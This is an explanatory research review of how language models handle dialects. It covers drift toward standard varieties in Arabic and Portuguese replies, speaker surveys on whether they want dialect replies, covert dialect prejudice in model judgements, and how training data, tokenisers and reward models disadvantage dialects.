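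Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (*AL-QASIDA*, 2024) measured the difference for Arabic before organising their contest. They tested nine models on the Arabic of Algeria, Egypt, Kuwait, Morocco, Palestine, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Syria. In the *monolingual* task, the user writes in a dialect and the model should answer in the same one. Native speakers translated eight instructions, such as "paraphrase this in your own words", and the researchers combined them with everyday phrases, encyclopaedia sentences, tweets and song lyrics. In the *cross-lingual* task, the user writes in English and asks for a reply in a named dialect. The test also includes translation between dialect and either English or Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

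The score for the first two tasks, ADI2, is the product of two estimates. For a reply *y* and a requested country *C*,

ADI2(*y*) = *P*(*y* is dialectal) × *P*(*y* is the Arabic of *C*).

One program rates the reply from 0 (Modern Standard Arabic, or MSA) to 1 (strongly colloquial Arabic). Another estimates which country's Arabic the reply is in, but it cannot distinguish dialect from MSA, so the score uses both.

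If a user asks for Egyptian and the reply gets 0.8 for dialect, 0.6 for Egypt and 0.2 for Sudan, its ADI2 is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A more lenient version adds up the probabilities for all the countries in the region. Egypt and Sudan add up to 0.8, so the regional score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A formal reply that gets only 0.05 for dialect cannot score above 0.05 in either version, even if the second program gives Egypt a probability of 1.

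The country program was trained on texts with a single label each, so overlap between dialects lowers the score. A fully dialectal reply that is equally good in Syria, Jordan and Palestine might score only 0.33 by country but would score 1 by region. A large gap between the country and regional scores may therefore just reflect overlap between dialects.

### Replies that drift into the standard

Almost all the ADI2 scores were below 0.5. In the cross-lingual task, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for four of the eight dialects. The scores correlated strongly with the estimate of how dialectal the replies were, at 0.99 in the cross-lingual task and 0.91 in the monolingual one. So when a model missed the requested dialect, it had usually written Modern Standard Arabic rather than a neighbouring dialect, and overlap between dialects was not the main reason for the low scores.

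In one conversation, a user greeted GPT-4o in Egyptian Arabic and got a reply close to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). When he asked it to speak Egyptian, it opened with three dialect words and then went back to MSA. Two replies later it offered to begin speaking Egyptian "from now on", in a sentence of pure MSA. Its seventh reply was the first to be mostly in dialect, after the user had listed the standard words he wanted it to avoid.

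Two Egyptians and a Syrian judged some of the output and found that GPT-4o and Command R+ fulfilled requests well and in fluent Arabic, but mostly not in the right dialect. Command R+ is made by the Canadian company Cohere, where the researchers worked. More dialectal replies were not significantly less fluent, and Robinson and colleagues conclude that models can write dialect well but tend not to. But three judges and 50 prompts per model may have been too few to detect a moderate loss of fluency, and some systems in the later contest did become less fluent as they used more dialect.

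Automatic translation scores also suggest that models understand dialects better than they write them. Models scored higher when translating from dialect into English than in the opposite direction, though this exaggerates the gap because exact-match scores penalise dialects without a fixed spelling. Translation between dialect and Modern Standard Arabic was worse still. The model's output was often further from the correct translation than the untranslated sentence was.

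Robinson and colleagues suspected that the later stages of training push models away from dialect, since people who write example answers for chatbots tend to use formal Modern Standard Arabic. The base versions of Cohere's models did preserve the user's dialect better than the finished versions. But they also followed instructions badly and tended to repeat the user's words, which makes a reply look more dialectal. Llama 3.1's finished version was among the best in the monolingual task, so fine-tuning and preference training do not always make a model worse at replying in dialect.

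Adding five example prompts with dialect answers to Command R+'s input raised its scores in both tasks and for every kind of text. This suggests that the model could write more dialect than it normally did.

*Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) compared how models internally represent MSA and 25 dialects, and found no dominant variety. If that is right, models' preference for MSA probably arises when they choose their words. The amount of MSA in the training data, its uniform spelling and preference training could all contribute, but the study did not separate them. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) uses AL-QASIDA's monolingual task to measure attempts to change the output by intervening inside the model. AL-QASIDA's own scores are for models from 2024, so they do not show how today's chatbots reply.

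### Portuguese and English

The drift can also occur where there is no diglossia and the variety has a standard orthography. Models often use Brazilian words and grammar even when the user writes in European Portuguese, which has its own standard but far less text than Brazilian Portuguese.

*ALBA* (Vieira, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests European Portuguese with 800 questions, 100 for each of eight areas such as syntax, wordplay and culture-bound meaning. Two language experts wrote the questions and checked each other's work. Unlike most tests of idioms and regional words, *ALBA* requires the model to write its answer. The questions on language variety ask a model to name a variety, point out the words that reveal it, or convert a text from one variety to another. One asks for an equally informal European version of the Brazilian sentence *Valeu, cara. A gente leva ele junto* ("Thanks,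 man. We'll take him along"). Others cover regional words within Portugal, from Trás-os-Montes in the north-east to Madeira and the Azores.

A language model grades the answers from 1 to 5. To calibrate it, the experts wrote and rated 720 sample answers, three for each of 240 questions. One question asks what "crocodile tears" means. The top answer gives the example of a driver who fakes tears to keep her *carta de condução*, the European Portuguese term for a driving licence. Another answer with the same explanation and example gets 4. It calls the licence *carteira de motorista*, as Brazilians do, and uses Brazilian verb forms.

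An answer in the wrong variety loses only one point, while an answer with the wrong meaning scores 1. That is reasonable for a question about an idiom, but it means a model could write Brazilian Portuguese throughout and still get a high average in some areas. Vieira and colleagues found that models' performance varied across the eight areas. The questions on language variety are a better measure of how strongly models favour Brazilian Portuguese than an overall score.

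In the 2024 paper *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English, including Jamaican, Kenyan, Scottish and Singaporean English. These models also mostly answered in the standard variety, and native speakers found more stereotyping and condescension in the replies to the non-standard varieties. When the researchers asked the models to imitate the user's style, the stereotyping got worse. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the result shows that a reply in dialect can be worse than one in the standard variety.

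### Do speakers want replies in dialect?

In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues asked 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, such as Low German, which technologies would be useful in their variety. Most lived in Germany, Switzerland or Austria.

| Technology | Consider it useful |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
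| Transcription of spoken dialect into standard German | 61% |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into written dialect | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands written dialect | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for dialect | 25% |

Respondents wanted to be understood in dialect much more than they wanted to be answered in it, and they preferred speech over text. Some worried that a machine would get their local form wrong. The same concern explains much of the opposition to spelling checkers, which would replace a person's own spellings with someone else's. About two thirds write in their dialect at least occasionally, but a similar share opposes an official spelling for it.

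Opinions also differed by region. Among Swiss respondents, 87 per cent wanted voice assistants to understand their dialect. Low German speakers were more favourable than other German and Austrian respondents to both a standard spelling and chatbots that answer in their variety. Low German is officially recognised as a language, and several spelling systems have already been proposed for it.

Blaschke and colleagues recruited the survey's respondents through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, so the sample is self-selected. About a third of the respondents actively work to preserve their dialect, but excluding this group hardly changed the order of preferences. Respondents were also judging imagined products in 2023, and a person may call a tool useful for the community without intending to use it.

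Black Americans gave similar answers to a different question about African American English. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 of them what a model should do in seven situations. They could choose mainstream American English, African American English, automatic adaptation to the user, a switch between the two, or no preference. Most answers favoured either mainstream English or the switch. Respondents preferred mainstream English for email and found automatic adaptation more acceptable in text messages.

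The text-message question was about autocomplete, in which the model finishes the user's own sentence. Matching the user's variety makes sense there because the message is sent under her name. But she may reasonably find it presumptuous for an assistant to address her in African American English, even if its grammar is perfect.

Sandoval and colleagues asked 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of real interviews and posts, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The models had been given two to five genuine examples. The judges rated the models' African American English about as authentic as the transcribed interviews, and did not find it mocking or offensive.

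*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) used 100 written dialogues in which a chatbot played a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant. Three models translated the chatbot's replies into African American English at three strengths. Speakers of the variety often rated these text chatbots below the standard English version. At the highest strength, the models made more than three spelling changes per reply to imitate pronunciation, so part of the objection may have been to the caricature, though even a convincing imitation may be unwelcome from a doctor.

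When Finch and colleagues turned the replies into audio, participants instead preferred an African American voice with light dialect features. The evaluation used prepared dialogues, and the human user in the recordings had a standard American voice, so participants judged someone else's conversation. Still, the result fits the German finding that people welcome dialect more in speech than in writing.

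*LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) says that no comparable survey covers Arabic speakers and calls for one. The same person might want Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) for one purpose, the local dialect for another, and English or French for a third. The German results cannot be assumed to hold for Arabic speakers, because German dialect speakers usually speak standard German as well, whereas many Arabic speakers are not proficient in MSA.

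### A setting or automatic imitation

The case for automatically replying in the user's dialect is strongest in Arabic. Robinson and colleagues point out that a formal Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) reply to a casual dialect message sounds unnatural. People who struggle with MSA also shouldn't have to read a menu in MSA to get an answer they can understand. If a message is strongly dialectal, replying in the same dialect is a sensible default.

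In most other cases, the evidence favours a setting that lets users choose the variety of the reply, with the standard variety as the default. Automatic identification is too unreliable, and many people want a dialect understood but not imitated. A wrong guess is worse when the model imitates a dialect than when it only interprets one, because the user sees the mistake in every sentence. But a setting is useful only if it works, and GPT-4o's Egyptian conversation shows how an explicit request can fail.

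A reply can also be regional without copying how people talk. The linguists who worked on *DialectLLM* marked which features users use and which an assistant should use in its replies. Depending on the variety, they ruled out up to 90 per cent of the eWAVE grammar features. All of them accepted that people use "like" as a filler, but none wanted an assistant to do so.

Native speakers of six varieties then compared replies that used the users' grammar with replies that used only the approved features. They preferred the replies with only the approved features in 81 per cent of pairs and the others in 4 per cent. Irish speakers chose the approved features almost every time, but Indian speakers did so in only 53 per cent of pairs and had no preference in most of the rest. An assistant can therefore use local words, such as "hot press" for an Irish linen closet, without copying the users' grammar.

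### What products offer

Google added 66 regional voices to its Gemini app on 16 November 2026. The company's announcement, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026), invites users to choose a "natural, local dialect". In linguistic terms, these are mainly accents. *Google expands Gemini's voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, and avoided exaggerating regional differences. By contrast, the doorbell company Ring included local slang in some of its recorded Scottish greetings.

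The voices cover American, British and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean. More than ten are British, including Geordie (Newcastle), Scouse (Liverpool), Welsh and Multicultural London English. They do not cover Arabic, German or Chinese, whose varieties differ much more than British accents do.

A user picks a voice in the settings, and Gemini uses it in spoken conversation and when reading written replies aloud. The text on the screen stays in the standard variety whichever voice is chosen. Speakers in the surveys favoured this kind of choice, and it means Gemini does not have to infer which accent to use. Finding the right voice takes some trial and error because Google does not label the voices by region and Gemini cannot tell the user which accent it is using. Keverenge adds that Gemini has previously had trouble keeping to one accent during a conversation.

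Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe model turns speech into text in over 85 languages and can handle regional accents and dialects, Android Authority reports. That is closer to what the German respondents wanted most. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google had Gemini speak Haryanvi, a variety from northern India. Business Today (2026) called the demonstration culturally important because global technology companies often ignore India's regional dialects.

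## How models judge people who write in dialect

A model can understand a message and still describe its writer as lazy or uneducated because of its dialect. People do this too. In the late 1990s, US researchers phoned landlords about advertised flats, using Standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. A researcher interviewed in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026) recalls that in these and similar experiments, landlords offered fewer viewings and less information to callers who sounded Black. A language model that screens tenants or job applicants could repeat this pattern across thousands of decisions.

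### The matched-guise test

Sociolinguists have measured this kind of prejudice since the 1960s with the *matched-guise* technique. Listeners hear the same content in two languages or accents and rate the speaker's character. Only the way of speaking changes, so it must account for any difference in the ratings. To test a language model, researchers show it the same content in two varieties and ask it about the author.

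The question of whether a tweet's author is intelligent has no right answer, unlike a maths problem, so the test measures only which traits the model links to the variety. Misreading is unlikely to explain much of the difference in how models describe authors, because *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that language models recognise matched texts in standard American English and in dialect as equivalent in meaning.

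### African American English

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, which *Nature* published that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They put a text *t* into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says *t* tends to be", and recorded *p*(*x* | *t*), the probability that the model gave to each possible next word *x*. They compared these probabilities for texts in African American English and standard American English. For instance, they paired "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" with a version beginning "I am so happy".

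The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English. It also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety, because people who use different dialects also tend to write about different things. The two sets gave similar results, so the main figures combine them. Some of the difference in those figures may come from the tweets' topics.

The 12 models tested ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, the adjectives most strongly linked to African American English were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top adjectives were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". They call associations triggered by dialect *covert* and those triggered by direct questions *overt*.

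The models' covert associations were more negative than any that psychologists recorded among Americans in studies from 1933 to 2012, and were closest to those from 1933. The comparison is loose, because those studies asked people about a named group, while the models described people based on their tweets. There is firmer evidence that the dialect itself triggered the stereotypes. Single features, such as "ain't" or the habitual "be", were enough to do so, and texts with more of these features triggered stronger stereotypes.

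Hofmann and colleagues also had the models match authors to occupations. The jobs most strongly linked to standard English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree. Those linked to African American English included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of a job's link to the dialect explained about 19 per cent of the variation in occupational prestige.

In a third experiment, the models decided hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They favoured conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants described as first-degree murderers, they favoured death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. No court works like this, and the high conviction rate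 even for standard English shows how artificial the task is. The experiment establishes the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size in a real legal system.

### Larger models and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English better, with lower perplexity, but had stronger covert stereotypes and weaker overt ones.

The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included preference training on human feedback. They scored the favourability of each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

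| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

After training with human feedback, the overt stereotypes became much more positive, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training teaches models to hide prejudice. They argue that developers know about open racism, filter it out of the training data and mark it down in feedback, but do nothing comparable about dialect. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, which may have differed in other ways too. It also doesn't show that human feedback made the covert bias worse; the gap between overt and covert stereotypes widened because the overt ones improved.

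### German dialects

African American English is associated with race, so a bias against it might be about race rather than dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* applied a similar test to seven regional varieties: Alemannic, Bavarian, Low German, North Frisian, Rhine Franconian, Ripuarian (which includes the dialect of Cologne) and Saterland Frisian. The researchers took 50 Wikipedia articles in each variety, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

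Each prompt described two writers, A and B. *Dialect usage* prompts showed a passage by each, one in dialect and one in standard German. *Dialect naming* prompts only stated that one writes in, say, Bavarian dialect and the other in standard German. The researchers tested six traits that Germans associate with dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, hot-tempered and uneducated.

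In the *association task*, the model assigned ten adjectives to the two writers, five for a trait and five for its opposite. The bias score is

*b* = *d*ₜ / (*d*ₜ + *d*ₒ) + *s*ₒ / (*s*ₜ + *s*ₒ) − 1,

where *d* counts the adjectives given to the dialect writer and *s* those given to the standard writer, with *t* for the trait and *o* for its opposite. Suppose that the dialect writer gets four words meaning "uneducated" and one meaning "educated", and the standard writer gets the reverse. The score is then 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time.

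Of the 120 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt, 113 showed a significant association. GPT-5 Mini's association score for "uneducated" reached 1.0 when it saw dialect text. Six of the seven non-significant results were for "friendly", the only positive trait. In nine of the 14 significant results for that trait, the models linked dialect speakers to unfriendly words, whereas surveys find that Germans associate dialect speakers with friendliness.

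In the *decision task*, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation, such as which of them should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which one for farmworkers. A stereotypical choice scored +1 and the reverse −1. GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 for "uneducated" with dialect text, so it followed the stereotype in about 95 per cent of cases. In this task, 117 of the 120 combinations were significant.

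Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing it. In the decision task, the two types of prompt differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming gave the higher score in 88 per cent of those. In the association task, naming gave the higher score in 70 per cent of 44 comparisons. This is the opposite of Hofmann and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 responds with praise to a direct question about African Americans. One likely reason is that developers train models to avoid racist and sexist statements but seldom consider dialect.

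Some of the scores are weaker evidence of prejudice than they appear. Guessing that a dialect writer lives in the country may be reasonable, because German dialects have more speakers outside the cities, but sending the writer to an anger-management workshop has no such justification. Encyclopaedia articles are also an unusual use of dialect. Many of the models' profiles of the dialect writers contained the word "linguist", which is a plausible guess about someone who writes Wikipedia articles in Saterland Frisian.

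Unfamiliar spelling did not fully explain the bias. When the researchers corrupted about half the words in standard German text, every model showed less bias against the corrupted text than against the dialect, except on friendliness. Hofmann and colleagues also ruled out a general bias against non-standard text as the explanation for their results.

### Race or prestige?

Comparing only standard American and African American English cannot show whether a model reacts to the speakers' race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and the less prestigious Nigerian Pidgin, in a study described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with one meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten open models. To see whether bias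 changes as contact becomes closer, they measured how strongly each model linked the writer to adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady" when judging the person as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate.

The experiment produced more than 500,000 scores and showed that models can attach different stereotypes to different varieties. In his interview with Smith, Abdullah says that ordinary tests of a model's output would miss this bias, because it lies in word probabilities, not in the final text. A slightly higher probability for "shady" can affect a system that ranks applicants by such probabilities, but it may never change a written answer. The German decision task is stronger evidence on whether bias affects written answers, because the models in it wrote out their choices.

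### Forced choices and real use

Most of these tests require the model to choose, with no option to say that it can't judge an author's honesty or education from the text, so a model that would normally decline to guess can look prejudiced. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets, one in standard and one in African American English, on 12 traits from 1 to 5. Bias was stronger when the model saw both tweets together than when it rated each alone. The German scores all come from side-by-side prompts, so they probably overstate the bias a model would show when describing the writer of a single message. But an employer who asks a chatbot to rank two applications sets up the same comparison.

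In Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, GPT-4 rated the professionalism of news texts from 1 to 10. It scored versions in Nigerian English lower than versions in standard English and called local features "informalities" or "errors", although Nigeria's national news media use Nigerian English. The test had only four pairs of texts, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

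Some companies use AI to transcribe job interviews and score the answers for clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Speech recognition makes far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, so a low score can result from an inaccurate transcript, a prejudiced judgement or both.

*VIBE* (2026) tested models that process audio directly, using recordings of real speakers and open-ended tasks instead of forced choices. Answers varied with accent, but more in some tasks than in others. On recordings of 24 people with different first languages, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, the lowest of the five tasks. Models ranked similarly for accent bias on a second set of recordings (a correlation of 0.76), so the differences between them are unlikely to be due to chance.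 The study covered foreign accents rather than regional dialects, but the low score for candidate reviews is a reason not to assume that the large effects in forced-choice job tests would carry over to recruitment.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found little overall difference in how models answered spoken requests for advice in six accents. An automatic judge repeatedly picked the best and worst replies, and the researchers converted its choices into a share for each accent. Equal treatment would give each accent 0.167. The shares ranged from 0.151 to 0.184, and no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The replies were almost equally respectful for all accents. However, one of the three models favoured southern British speakers over Eastern European ones by 0.59 points for helpfulness, a difference that the pooled results largely hid.

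Complaints about products in use mostly concern poor replies rather than judgements of character. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, reports that Amazon's shopping assistant gave vague or wrong answers to questions in African American English, and that a phone assistant at Derby City Council struggled when a radio presenter used the words "mardy" and "duck". There is better evidence that biased judgements influence the people who receive them. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, and their choices followed the bias in the recommendations. That bias concerned race, but the result suggests that people who make the final decision won't reliably correct a model's prejudice against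 dialect either.

### Does better comprehension reduce the bias?

The evidence so far suggests that it does not. In the German study, larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. The table shows how often, among the comparisons with a significant difference:

| Task | Dialect named | Dialect text shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning adjectives | 14 of 19 | 18 of 20 |
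| Making decisions | 17 of 18 | 22 of 22 |

Hofmann and colleagues found the same pattern for African American English. Larger models predicted the dialect better and stereotyped its speakers more.

Part of this trend may come from how the scores work. A model that answers at random gets a bias score near 0, and the smaller German models were more likely to ignore instructions, so some of them may look fair only because they did the task badly. A model also has to recognise a text as Bavarian before it can apply stereotypes about Bavarians, so the bias may depend on some understanding of the dialect.

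The naming experiment gives the clearest reason to treat comprehension and prejudice as separate problems. A prompt that only says someone writes in Alemannic dialect contains no dialect to misunderstand, yet it generally produced more bias than a full passage did. Similarly, *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) paired the same native English recording with pictures of different people, and most of the commercial models reported a foreign accent when the face was Asian. Training a model on more Bavarian text may help it understand Bavarian, but a developer who wants it to treat Bavarians fairly has to test for that separately.

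## Why training on a major language leaves its dialects behind

"He be buildin' houses" is African American English for "he builds houses regularly". A model can learn from a sentence like this only if someone writes it down and posts it online, and if the developer's filters keep the page. The tokeniser then cuts the sentence into pieces, and the model learns to predict them. Each of these steps can put a dialect at a disadvantage, and so can preference training. Most of the evidence on individual steps concerns African American English, for which researchers have pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in dialect and one in standard English.

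### How little dialect reaches the training data

Most dialect is spoken and never written down. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated how much African American English appears in 12 open collections of mainly English training text. They used a classifier developed on tweets to pick out the documents whose most likely variety was African American English. Such documents made up 0.18 per cent of RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection of web pages, and 0.07 per cent of the widely used C4. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009 per cent, or about one in 110,000.

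The true shares may be even lower. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents and found recognisable dialect features in only 45 per cent of those that the classifier had rated 50 to 60 per cent likely to be African American English, and in 23 per cent of those it had rated above 90 per cent. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. However, the classifier also missed dialect passages inside mostly standard documents, which would make the true shares higher.

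Much of the dialect text is unlike everyday speech. The three speakers judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts with dialect features were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things. About 12 per cent of the documents the classifier picked out shared long runs of words with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 therefore learns African American English partly from songs and advertising.

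In dialects without a fixed spelling, each word's few appearances are also spread over several written forms. Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues (2025), in *Make Every Letter Count*, took 10,000 German words and found the ten most similarly spelled words for each in the Bavarian Wikipedia, which encourages contributors to spell as they see fit. Native speakers then marked which ones were translations. On average, German words with a Bavarian equivalent had 2.61 Bavarian spellings. For *zweisprachig* ("bilingual"), writers used *zwaasprochig*, *zwaspråchig* and others. The search covered only the ten closest matches, so the real number is probably higher.

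### Filters that remove dialect or relabel it

Developers clean web text in several passes. Those who want English discard pages that a language-identification program scores low for English. Quality filters then remove text that looks like junk. *AboutMe* (2024) reproduces a range of these filters. Some apply simple rules, while others score a page by how closely it resembles reference text such as Wikipedia.

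Like an Arabic tweet, a web page may have no single correct label. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes this problem for very short texts and closely related varieties. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Citing two audits of web data, it adds that mistaking a smaller language for its more prominent relative is among the most frequent errors. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's translation system for 200 languages, warns that language identifiers trained on fluent sentences may also fail on informal web text that is ungrammatical or incomplete.

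When a dialect has no label of its own, the program may file its text under the standard language. The model can still learn from that text, but the developer cannot see how much dialect there is or collect more of it. If the text does not resemble any known language closely enough, the developer loses it.

A language filter does not always remove regional varieties. *Dolma* (2024), an open English collection, tested its filter on the International Corpus of English, which has speech and writing from nine countries. The filter kept every document at the threshold used for the collection, a score of 0.5 for English, and would have kept most of them at 0.9. But the corpus represents national varieties of English, so the result is little evidence of how the filter would treat a short post in African American English.

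Deas and colleagues compared how 16 language, toxicity and quality filters scored pages in African American English and in mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English pages. The pages in the two sets were not translations of each other, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap. Two of the other three filters used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so favoring text that resembles Wikipedia was not the main problem.

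C4's list of banned words removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those classified as African American English, according to Deas and colleagues. It removed many texts that the native speakers considered unsuitable for a model, but it also changed which grammatical features remained. Leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most commonly detected feature before the list was applied and far less common afterwards.

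Better filters could recover only part of the missing text. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation than dialect tweets or lyrics, but the web contains few such transcripts. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### Split words and harder predictions

A tokeniser might have a single token for "building" but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. *The Dialect Tax* compared tweets in African American English with their standard English versions. The dialect versions needed about one extra token every 14 words, averaged over the tokenisers of seven models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3. In a second set of texts, generated by rules, the Appalachian, African American and Chicano English versions needed more tokens than the standard ones, but the Indian and Singaporean versions needed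 fewer. The Indian and Singaporean texts may just have fewer words, so this does not show that the tokenisers suit those varieties better.

Extra tokens increase the computation needed to process a request. One experiment tested whether they also cause mistakes by giving nine open models the ReDial reasoning problems one character at a time, so that no dialect word was split more finely than its standard equivalent. If uneven splitting were the main cause of the dialect gap, the gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change. However, the models had learned from text split in the usual way, so the experiment cannot show whether a different tokeniser during training would have helped.

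Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, compared tokenisation with task performance across many languages. They divided the number of tokens in a sentence by the number in its English translation. With the tokeniser of mBERT, an older multilingual model, this ratio was 1.26 for German and 2.19 for Kannada, a language of southern India. Higher ratios went with lower scores when a model had to find the answer to a question in a passage. But in the two models that were best at identifying dialects, higher ratios went with better identification, perhaps because smaller tokens preserve differences in spelling. Because the ratio compares every variety with English, it mixes differences between languages with differences between dialects, so these correlations are only indirect evidence about the gap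 between a language and its dialects.

Regardless of tokenisation, dialect is harder for the model to predict. In *The Dialect Tax*, the average penalty per token on ReDial was 0.56 higher in African American English, equivalent to about 75 per cent higher perplexity.

The researcher also computed the *gradient* for each problem, the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. If a model learned mainly from meaning, the dialect and standard versions of a problem should have similar gradients. But their average similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. So wording affected the gradients more than meaning did, which suggests that what a model learns from a standard text does not fully carry over to its dialect version.

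Deleting 15 per cent of the letters from the standard text lowered the similarity about as much, to 0.36. But the model coped better with damaged text than with dialect. African American English lowered its accuracy by 3.09 points, while no kind of damage lowered it by more than 1.23. All these measurements come from finished models, so they show that the models are less prepared for dialect but not which stage caused this.

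### Reward models and African American English

Preference training uses a scoring model, usually called a *reward model*, which learns from pairs of answers in which people, for example, have marked the better one. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They converted the prompts and answers into African American English using rules for grammar and pronunciation. A reward model is right when it scores the preferred answer higher.

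All 17 reward models did worse in African American English, by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", the answer marked as better is a refusal. One model chose the refusal in mainstream English, but chose the answer that gave a PIN when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Both answers in the dialect test are in dialect, so it measures how well the models judge answers, not whether they penalise dialect.

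To test whether the models score African American English lower than mainstream English, Mire and colleagues compared the scores for the same text in both varieties. With the rule-made versions, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, usually by a wide margin. With 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The rule-made text may explain the contrast, because speakers had rated the naturalness of such text at only about 3 out of 5. However, the human-written pairs were not answers to any prompt, so the models were scoring text in a form they are rarely given.

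*The Dialect Tax* found similarly unstable preferences in ten reward models. It paired the standard English and African American English versions of each ReDial problem with the same correct answer. The models tended to score the standard English version higher for coding problems and the African American English version higher for logic and planning, but all the differences were small. They also scored dialect words higher than standard ones when the words appeared alone, without context.

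There is therefore good evidence that reward models score dialect answers less accurately, but mixed evidence on whether they score them lower for being in dialect. Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favoured mainstream replies even to prompts in African American English. This could help explain why chatbots drift into the standard variety, since later training can change regional behaviour, as instruction tuning did when it raised the American bias in LocQA. But neither study trained a chatbot with these reward models, so their effect on chatbots' replies is an inference.

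### Why resemblance to the standard both helps and misleads

Models would handle dialects far worse if the dialects shared nothing with the standard language. A model trained on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) has already learned many of the words and much of the grammar in a Moroccan sentence it has never seen. Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *From FusHa to Folk*, tested how much this overlap helps, using older Arabic models that analyse text but do not write it. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal values to label parts of speech, find names and judge sentiment. If a simple classifier succeeds, the model must already represent the relevant information.

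Models trained mainly on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) generally did well on the dialects and sometimes beat models built for one dialect. The specialised models were consistently better only when they had a lot of dialect text. The amount ranged from 20 million tokens for an Algerian model to 2.7 billion for a Saudi one, compared with 12.6 billion for the MSA model. Transfer from MSA tended to be weaker for dialects farther from Yemen. The researchers used Yemen as a geographical stand-in for MSA because linguists have found Yemeni and nearby dialects close to Classical Arabic. Models trained on all the dialects together showed signs of interference, meaning that learning some dialects reduced performance on others.

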